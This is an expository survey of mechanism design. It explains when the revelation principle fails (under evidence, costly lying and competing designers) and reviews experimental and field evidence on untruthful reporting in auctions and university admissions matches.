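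Evidence can also make commitment unnecessary. In an example from Lipman, the agent's type is a whole number from 1 to 1000, and 1000 is twice as likely as any other. Type 1000 can prove nothing, while every other type can prove its number or stay silent. The designer chooses a number, and the agent wants it as high as possible.

Suppose the designer gains only if she picks the agent's exact type. Without commitment, she responds to silence by choosing 1000, so everyone stays silent and she is right with probability 2/1001. If she can commit to choosing 0 after silence, every type that has proof presents it, and she is right with probability 999/1001.

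Now suppose instead that her loss is the square of her error. Without commitment, types 1 to 61 stay silent along with type 1000, and she responds to silence with the average of this group, 61.76. Her expected loss is about 1,835. If she committed to responding to silence with 0, every type with proof would show it, but the error for type 1000 would grow, and her expected loss would rise to about 1,998. Lipman shows that no other commitment helps her either. Commitment also doesn't help in any problem with one agent in which the designer chooses between two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an application.

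### When lying is costly

Lies can also be possible but costly. In Kephart's example, a buyer inspects a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten, and wants to accept it only if it is fresh or decent. The seller gets 20 if the buyer accepts, and can use dyes and scents to disguise the crate. Making a decent crate look fresh or a rotten one look decent costs 10, and making a rotten one look fresh costs 30.

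If the buyer accepts every crate that looks decent or better, a seller with a rotten crate pays 10 for dye and gains 10. If she accepts only crates that look fresh, a seller with a decent crate pays 10 and gains 10, while one with a rotten crate would have to pay 30 and so doesn't dye it. The buyer then accepts decent and fresh crates and rejects rotten ones, as she wants, but only because sellers dye decent crates to look fresh.

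If the buyer can charge fees, she can make honesty possible by accepting decent-looking crates for a fee of 10. A seller with a decent crate still gains 10, but one with a rotten crate would get 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 from disguising it as decent.

The same idea works more widely if payoffs are quasilinear. Write c(a, r) for what it costs type a to send report r, and s(b) for the report that type b sends in the original mechanism. The direct mechanism charges type b the cost c(b, s(b)) that it no longer has to incur. If type a falsely reports b, it pays c(a, b) plus that charge, whereas in the original it could have had the same outcome for c(a, s(b)). It therefore gains nothing by lying as long as

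c(a, s(b)) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, s(b)).

This is a triangle inequality, under which a direct lie never costs more than two smaller ones. If every lie costs either nothing or an infinite amount, the inequality reduces to the nested range condition. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary. In the produce example, disguising a rotten crate as fresh costs 30, more than the 10 + 10 for two smaller lies, yet the fee works because the crate is worth only 20 to the seller.

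If the designer cannot charge fees, the triangle inequality is not enough to guarantee the revelation principle. Suppose disguising a rotten crate as fresh cost 20, and an accepted crate were worth 15. The inequality would hold, but a seller could still gain 5 by spending 10 to make a rotten crate look decent, so only the rule that accepts fresh-looking crates would work. Kephart gives necessary and sufficient conditions for several such cases, depending on whether payments may change and whether the agent must end up as well off as before.

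*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) says that Myerson's revelation principle does apply when misreporting is costly, which is compatible with the results above because it uses "report" differently. There, the agent first reports her type for free, and producing a costly score is an action that a mediator then recommends. Kephart, by contrast, asks whether the costly report itself can be truthful, and in the produce example it cannot be unless the buyer charges a fee.

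### Designers who compete

An agent may deal with several designers at once, a situation called *common agency*. Consider a retailer who has to stock two brands. Each manufacturer can deliver a small or a large consignment on fixed terms, and large ones depress the market. The retailer likes the two brands to have equal space. The payoffs are:

| Consignments (A, B) | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B | Retailer |
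|---|---|---|---|
| Small, small | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Large, small | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Small, large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Large, large | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Everyone knows these numbers, so the retailer has only one type, and a direct mechanism amounts to a single offer. Each manufacturer then does better by offering a large consignment, whatever the other manufacturer offers, so each ends up with 1.

Suppose instead that both manufacturers let the retailer choose between a small and a large consignment. She takes two small ones, her favourite combination, and each manufacturer gets 3. If A offers only a large one, the retailer prefers to take a large one from B as well, and A gets 1. Offering both sizes is therefore an equilibrium.

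The construction would replace B's menu with the one consignment the retailer takes from it. This changes nothing for the retailer as long as A keeps its menu, but A could then deliver a large consignment and earn 4. The proof assumes that everything outside the mechanism stays fixed, but here the rival designer can react. The retailer's preference between B's offers also depends on what A has offered, so her original type does not determine her choice.

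Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proposed in 1999 that agents should report everything that matters to them, including the mechanisms that the other designers offer. This restores the principle in a form that is hard to use. Designer A's mechanism may depend on reports about B's, which may depend on reports about A's, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters proved that a language rich enough to describe all these mechanisms exists, but searching through it for an equilibrium is impractical.

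A more practical answer is the *menu theorem*, due to Peters in 2001 and to David Martimort and Lars Stole in 2002. Any equilibrium in which designers use arbitrary mechanisms has a counterpart with the same outcomes in which each designer offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose. This extends the taxation principle to several designers. As Pavan and Calzolari (2010) point out in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, the theorem does not identify which menus to consider or what the agent will choose from them.

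Their own solution is to ask the agent for her type and for the contracts she is choosing with the other designers. Manufacturer B would ask the retailer which size she is taking from A and deliver the same size. If she takes a large consignment from A, she wants a large one from B, so she answers truthfully. In general, let B's mechanism assign contract r(θ, a) when the agent reports type θ and contract a with A. It is incentive compatible if

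u(a, r(θ, a); θ) ≥ u(a, r(θ′, a′); θ) for all θ, θ′, a and a′.

The agent reports the contract she is signing elsewhere, not the mechanism that produced it, so there is no infinite regress. The manufacturer can still respond to a rival's deviation without knowing exactly what the rival offered.

Pavan and Calzolari show that these extended reports reproduce every equilibrium in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice with each designer depends only on her type and her other contracts. An agent who is indifferent between options might also base her choice on contracts that she turned down from a rival. With three or more designers, her punishment might then depend on which designer deviated. The mechanism can handle this by also asking her to name any designer who has deviated. To reproduce equilibria in which she randomises, it has to offer her a set of equally good contracts after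 each report. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that either complication matters much in practice, since a buyer's purchases from one shop rarely depend on what she declined to buy in another.

Peters showed in 2003 that single offers are enough when one designer's contract does not affect the others in certain ways. This condition often holds when designers respond to the agent only with money. It typically fails when they respond with a whole plan of action, as when firms lobby a policymaker by promising how they will set prices and invest.

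If designers share several agents, those agents can tell one designer what another is offering. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) explains that sellers can sustain collusive outcomes by committing to punish a rival whenever buyers report that the rival has changed its offer. An analyst who let buyers report only their own values would miss this possibility. Doval and Smolin also cite a 2025 result by Andrea Attar and co-authors that competing designers can achieve more outcomes if they can send messages to agents before the agents report.

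The original principle can still hold when designers compete. Forges and colleagues study corporations that affect one another, each made up of a principal and her own agents. An agent cannot switch to another principal and sees only his own principal's mechanism, so he has no information to report beyond his type. They prove that, with the other corporations' behaviour held fixed, each principal can restrict attention to honest and obedient direct mechanisms. Several of their results fail if all the mechanisms are public, because agents in one corporation can then react to a change in another's mechanism.

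## Whether people report truthfully and what their reports show

When a mechanism satisfies its incentive constraints, reporting truthfully is an agent's best choice, but she still has to recognise this. Strategy-proof mechanisms provide the clearest test, because anyone who understands one knows she cannot gain from a false report, whatever she believes about the others. Many people still submit false reports to these mechanisms, both in laboratories and in real admissions systems.

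### Bidding above one's value

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, five or ten bidders competed for one item. The experimenters drew each bidder's value at random between $0 and $28.30, and the winner earned their value minus the price. Kagel and Levin counted a bid as equal to the value if the two were within five cents.

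| Auction | Bidders | Bids below value | Bids equal to value | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 5 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| First-price | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Second-price | 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Second-price | 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

The students responded to the price rule, since they shaded their bids in the first-price auction. But most bids in the second-price auction were too high, by about a dollar on average whatever the bidder's value.

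Kagel and Levin suggest that people do not naturally ask when bidding above their value would change the result. It does so only when they would pay more than the object is worth. Experience does little to correct them, because the winner lost money only about a quarter of the time. Only 2 of the 21 subjects finished with five or more consecutive rounds of bidding exactly their value.

### When a dominant strategy is obvious

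Planning to quit an ascending auction at 60 has the same consequences as bidding 60 in a second-price auction, so the two formats have the same direct mechanism. Yet Kagel and Levin report that in earlier experiments with ascending auctions, bidders settled on the dominant strategy after a few rounds.

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) attributes the difference to what a bidder has to compare. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever the agent could first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of following it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every type has an obviously dominant strategy.

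Suppose a buyer in an ascending auction values the item at 60. Quitting at any price gives her 0. At a price of 44, staying until the price reaches 60 cannot give her less than that, and above 60, staying cannot give her more. In a second-price auction, the worst outcome of bidding 60 is 0, while the best outcome of bidding 70 is to win at a price close to 0 and gain almost 60. A bid of 60 would also win at that price, but to see this she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, which economists call *contingent reasoning*.

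Li makes the idea precise with agents who know which outcomes each action can lead to, but not how the outcomes of different actions line up. Suppose such an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and chooses between L and R without seeing the other player's move, l or r:

| | Game 1, other plays l | Game 1, other plays r | Game 2, other plays l | Game 2, other plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays L | A | C | A | C |
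| Agent plays R | B | D | D | B |

L is dominant in game 1 but not in game 2, where R is better against r. The agent cannot tell the games apart, because L leads to A or C and R leads to B or D in both. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that looks the same to such an agent.

Obvious strategy-proofness also protects agents from a designer who misstates what others have done. Suppose the designer talks to each agent privately and can commit only to promises whose violation that agent would detect. Li shows that she can then carry out exactly the rules that an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can implement.

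### The same rule in two formats

Li tested the theory on 144 subjects at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten second-price auctions, and the other half ten ascending auctions. All then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner also had to beat the second-highest bid by a hidden random amount of up to $3. Li added the variant in case subjects did better in ascending auctions only because they had seen them before.

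The same subjects also played a *serial dictatorship*, in which players take turns choosing among four money prizes. In the sealed version, each player submits a ranking of the prizes, and the computer picks for them. In the dynamic version, each player picks from the remaining prizes when their turn comes. Another 404 subjects played this game once for stakes twelve times as high.

| | Sealed reports | Dynamic format |
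|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Average error in the unfamiliar variant, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Serial dictatorships with a wrong outcome, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Serial dictatorships with a wrong outcome, played once for higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

The error is the absolute difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The errors in the second-price auction were larger than the profit of about $4 that an honest winner would have expected. In the sealed serial dictatorship, the most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first and the best prize second.

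### A revelation principle for taking turns

A designer who wants obvious strategy-proofness cannot consider only direct mechanisms. In the usual construction, the buyer reports her value once and the mechanism answers all later questions for her. She therefore has to compare reports at the start, when a price near 0 is still possible. In the ascending auction, she decides whether to stay at 44 after every price below 44 has been ruled out.

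Mackenzie (2020), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, replaces direct mechanisms with *round table mechanisms*, in which agents take turns making public announcements about their private information. An ascending auction fits this form if the auctioneer asks each buyer in turn whether their value is above 1, then whether it is above 2, and so on. If any mechanism implements a rule in obviously dominant strategies, some round table mechanism does too. For rules that involve chance, the designer may first have to draw one of several round table mechanisms at random.

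The 2018 working paper version of Mackenzie's article also shows that a rule without chance has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism exactly when honesty is an ordinary dominant strategy in some round table mechanism that yields it. Because announcements are public, the others could respond in the worst possible way to an honest announcement and in the best possible way to a false one, so a dominant strategy must already pass Li's worst-against-best comparison. The working paper adds that agents need to announce only their rankings if there are finitely many outcomes and nobody is indifferent between any two. Carroll's similar result about rankings relied on agents' preferences depending on one another's information, which is unnecessary here.

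The round table principle narrows the search much less than the original revelation principle does, because the designer still has to decide who speaks when and what to ask. For some rules, no order of questions works. Li proves this for *top trading cycles*, a standard procedure for exchanging objects, when three or more people take part.

Asking questions in turn can also reduce communication, a burden the revelation principle leaves out. In a direct mechanism, a bidder for any combination of 30 objects would have to report more than a billion values, one for each bundle. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation, even one that asks questions in turn, must in the worst case also communicate at least one price for each bundle. Direct mechanisms can also require too much computation. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2004 that in some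 settings the best truthful mechanism requires the designer to solve an intractable problem, while another mechanism leaves that problem to the agent. The designer does equally well if the agent can solve it and better if the agent cannot. A designer who accepts an approximate result can use a simpler mechanism. Li notes that if the objects are substitutes and agents' types are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the greatest possible expected welfare.

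### What makes the clock easier

Li's two auction formats differ in more than one way. Bidders in the ascending auction act step by step, but they also watch a price clock and see rivals leave. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang 2026) reviews a 2022 experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch introduced these features separately. In one treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the result. The clock doesn't change the available strategies, so the auction is still not obviously strategy-proof.

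| Change | Share of the total reduction in bidding errors |
|---|---|
| Showing a clock after sealed bids | About 50% |
| Letting bidders act while the clock runs | 12% (not statistically significant) |
| Showing when rivals quit | Almost 40% |

The dominant strategy becomes obvious in Li's sense only when bidders can act while the clock runs, so most of the improvement must have another cause. Zhang proposes that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a buyer's value is 60. Raising her bid from 58 to 59 matters only if the highest rival bid is 58, and she then gains 2. Raising it from 61 to 62 matters only if the highest rival bid is 61, and she then loses 1. A buyer who keeps making such comparisons ends up at 60 without having to consider a long list of cases.

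Experiments with matching give more support to Li's account. Bó and Hakimov (2024) compared three versions of a serial dictatorship. Subjects chose honestly 72 per cent of the time when they submitted lists, 75 per cent when they named one object at a time in a procedure that was not obviously strategy-proof, and 98 per cent when the procedure was obviously strategy-proof. But in a 2026 experiment on rationing by Brown, Stephenson and Velez, an obviously strategy-proof procedure led to more actions consistent with the dominant strategy without making the intended outcome more frequent.

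Neither theory captures every kind of difficulty. Solving a Sudoku is an obviously dominant strategy for someone paid only for the right solution, since every wrong answer earns nothing. Li makes the same point about multiple-choice mathematics tests. Zhang's criterion does classify Sudoku as hard, because correcting one cell of a grid with several errors brings no reward. No one has yet tested Zhang's account directly, but Zhang plans to.

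### Applicants who turn down money

Participants in laboratory experiments get a few minutes of instruction and lose a few dollars if they make a mistake. University applicants have much more at stake and months to learn the rules. Many admissions systems use *deferred acceptance*. Applicants submit ranked lists, and a computer applies to each applicant's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its best applicants up to its capacity and rejects the rest, and the computer applies to the rejected applicants' next choices. When no applications remain, the provisional places become final. A failed application never hurts an applicant's chances further down the list, so ranking programmes honestly is a dominant strategy.

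Researchers usually cannot check whether a ranking is honest. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found an exception in the Israeli match for graduate study in psychology, where some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship. The scholarships came without conditions, nobody outside the match saw the lists, and the organisers told applicants repeatedly that honesty was best. Of 704 lists in 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 137 (19.5 per cent) ranked it above the funded one or left the funded one out. Of these, 73 included both places with the unfunded one higher, which cannot be explained by applicants omitting options to save effort, as some might.

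The same problem appears on a larger scale in Hungary, where about 100,000 people a year apply for bachelor's degrees through one system. Applicants who list a programme without a tuition waiver can, for free, also list the same programme with a waiver. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 per cent of applicants gave up the chance of a waiver by not doing so. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of these choices cost the applicant money, an average of $6,600. These figures imply that between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent of all applicants lost money.

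Shorrer and Sóvágó's earlier version, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), shows that these mistakes also affect other applicants. A waiver that one applicant fails to request goes to someone else, typically from a poorer family. More people also get into college, because many applicants will attend only if they receive a waiver. The mechanism therefore does not carry out the rule its designers chose, though it would if everyone ranked honestly.

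The evidence on the match that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals comes from surveys. Hassidim and colleagues summarise one by Alex Rees-Jones, in which 17 per cent of 579 students reported that their list differed from their true preference order. Only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons, while the others mentioned family, location or a mistake. Family and location are arguably preferences, so 17 per cent may be too high. It could also be too low, because people may hide or forget what they did. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned 53 applicants who had demonstrably misranked a funded place, only 29 admitted it.

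### Confusion, cheap mistakes and fear of disappointment

Confusion is the simplest explanation for misreporting. In a 2014 survey of 367 Israeli applicants, 18 per cent thought it helped to rank programmes where they had a better chance, but most of them could not explain why. Applicants who had misranked funding mostly mentioned slim chances or a wish to improve their odds. Shorrer and Sóvágó report that, in an experiment with deferred acceptance, Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek also found more mistakes among people with lower cognitive ability.

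The same people make more mistakes about options that are harder to get, which confusion alone does not explain. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business, economics, law and the social sciences, and misranking in these fields more than quadrupled. Even within a single list from before the reform, applicants made more mistakes about programmes where waivers were harder to get. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found a similar effect of expected competition in their experiment. Shorrer and Sóvágó conclude that people are careless about options they do not expect to get, and the published version of this analysis, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), also describes the mistakes as a response to incentives. But the applicants who lost $6,600 could have had the waiver, so many must be too pessimistic about their chances.

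A third explanation is that some misreports are not mistakes. Suppose an applicant values a funded place at 10 and an unfunded one at 8. She is sure of the unfunded place and has a 10 per cent chance of the funded one. She compares what she gets with what she expected, and feels a loss three times as strongly as a gain of the same size.

- If she ranks the unfunded place first, she gets 8 for certain.
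- If she ranks honestly, the places are worth 8.2 to her on average. The likely disappointment costs her 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.54, and the possible pleasant surprise adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18. Her total is 7.84.

She therefore prefers to give up the funded place. If her chance of getting it were 60 per cent, her total from honesty would be 8.24, and she would rank honestly. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) generalises this argument and constructs admission chances that make a dishonest list strictly optimal.

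Loss aversion and carelessness both predict more misreporting when a place is hard to get, so the Hungarian reform cannot separate them. The difference matters to a designer because a better explanation of the mechanism would help a careless or confused applicant, while a loss-averse one may already understand it perfectly. Deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for a loss-averse applicant, because her utility depends on her expectations as well as on the place she gets.

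### Explaining the mechanism

If people misreport mainly because they are confused, a better explanation should help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, gave each of 542 participants one of five descriptions. A *menu description* explains that the others' reports determine which prizes a participant can get, and that she receives the one she ranked highest among them. Participants then ranked four prizes in ten paid rounds against three computer players and took a test on whether honesty could ever hurt them.

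| What participants learned | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| How deferred acceptance works, in the traditional description | 56% | 56% |
| How deferred acceptance works, in a full menu description | 58% | 50% |
| That the mechanism is strategy-proof, in a textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| That the mechanism is strategy-proof, in a short menu description | 71% | 59% |

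Three quarters of the participants who learned the traditional procedure could work out its result correctly on the first attempt, yet they scored barely better on the test than those who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description raised the average score by 17 points but honest ranking by only 11. Participants who scored below about 75 per cent ranked honestly around half the time, however much they had understood, while those who scored higher mostly did so 80 to 100 per cent of the time. This supports the confusion account, though participants who pay more attention may both score higher on the test and rank honestly more often.

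Menu descriptions have had mixed results elsewhere. Zhang reports that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told second-price bidders that their rivals' bids set a price and their own bid decided only whether they bought at it. With five bidders, this did not change how often people bid their value. A similar description did increase honesty in a voting mechanism that selects the median vote. Zhang's explanation is that bidders given the auction description still submit a single number and have no reason to compare it with the next one up.

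### Reading preferences from reports

Researchers and officials use the lists that applicants submit to measure how popular schools are and to predict the effects of new policies. Each list is a choice among the available reports, and even a sensible applicant's list can differ from her preferences. She may leave out a school that will certainly reject her, since listing it would gain her nothing.

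Suppose schools A, B, C and D admit students by exam score, and the lowest scores they accept turn out to be 90, 70, 60 and 50. A student with a score of 75 lists B and then D, and B admits her. The conclusions an analyst can draw depend on what he assumes about her behaviour.

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Her list is honest and complete | B is her favourite, D is second, and both are better than A and C |
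| She put the schools she listed in the right order | B is better than D |
| She got the best school that her score allowed | B is better than C and D |

If her true order is A, B, C, D, an analyst who assumes that her list is complete and honest will wrongly conclude that she ranks B above A, D above A, and D above C. The other two assumptions lead to no false conclusions.

*Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) studies what follows from assuming that students list schools in their true order of preference. This assumption is useful when the system limits the length of lists, because deferred acceptance is then no longer strategy-proof. Whichever schools a student lists, putting them in their true order is still always at least as good as any other order, so the list reveals part of the student's true ranking.

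The assumption that students got the best school their scores allowed is called *stability*. It lets an analyst treat each student's assignment as a choice from the schools she could have attended. In a standard statistical model of choice, the probability that student i attends school s is

exp(Vᵢₛ) / Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ),

where Vᵢₛ is the part of the school's value to her that depends on things the analyst can observe, such as distance. Under stability, the sum covers only the schools whose cutoffs she met. An analyst who trusts the lists would apply the same formula to her first choice and sum over every school.

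Counting the students who rank a school first can give a very different estimate of its popularity from looking at the choices of students who could attend it. Suppose 80 of 100 students prefer school A to school B, with the same share at every score, and only 40 have scores high enough for A. If the other 60 know this and leave A off their lists, only 32 lists put A first, which suggests that 32 per cent prefer A. Among the 40 who could attend either school, 32 attend A, which gives the correct figure of 80 per cent.

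*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of these methods, reports that researchers increasingly rely on stability when schools rank students strictly by priority. Gabrielle Fack, Julien Grenet and Yinghua He showed in 2019 that, as the number of students grows, stability is more likely to hold than honest reporting in such systems. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and He found dominated choices in Australian college admissions and proposed a similar approach for applicants who know their chances. Shorrer and Sóvágó warn that taking lists at face value can also distort particular findings. For example, if families avoid popular schools where they face strong competition, and have priority at nearby schools, an analyst will overestimate how much they care about distance.

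The Hungarian data allow a rough comparison of the two methods, because nearly everyone presumably prefers a programme with a waiver to the same programme without one. Trusting the lists gives the wrong answer for about 11 per cent of applicants, while trusting the assignments does so only for those of them who could have had the waiver, about 2 per cent of all applicants.

An analyst who relies on stability uses only each student's assignment and ignores the rest of the student's list. The assignments also don't show how students with low scores feel about a school that would have rejected them. To predict how many of them would attend school A if it lowered its cutoff, the analyst has to assume that they resemble the students who already qualify.
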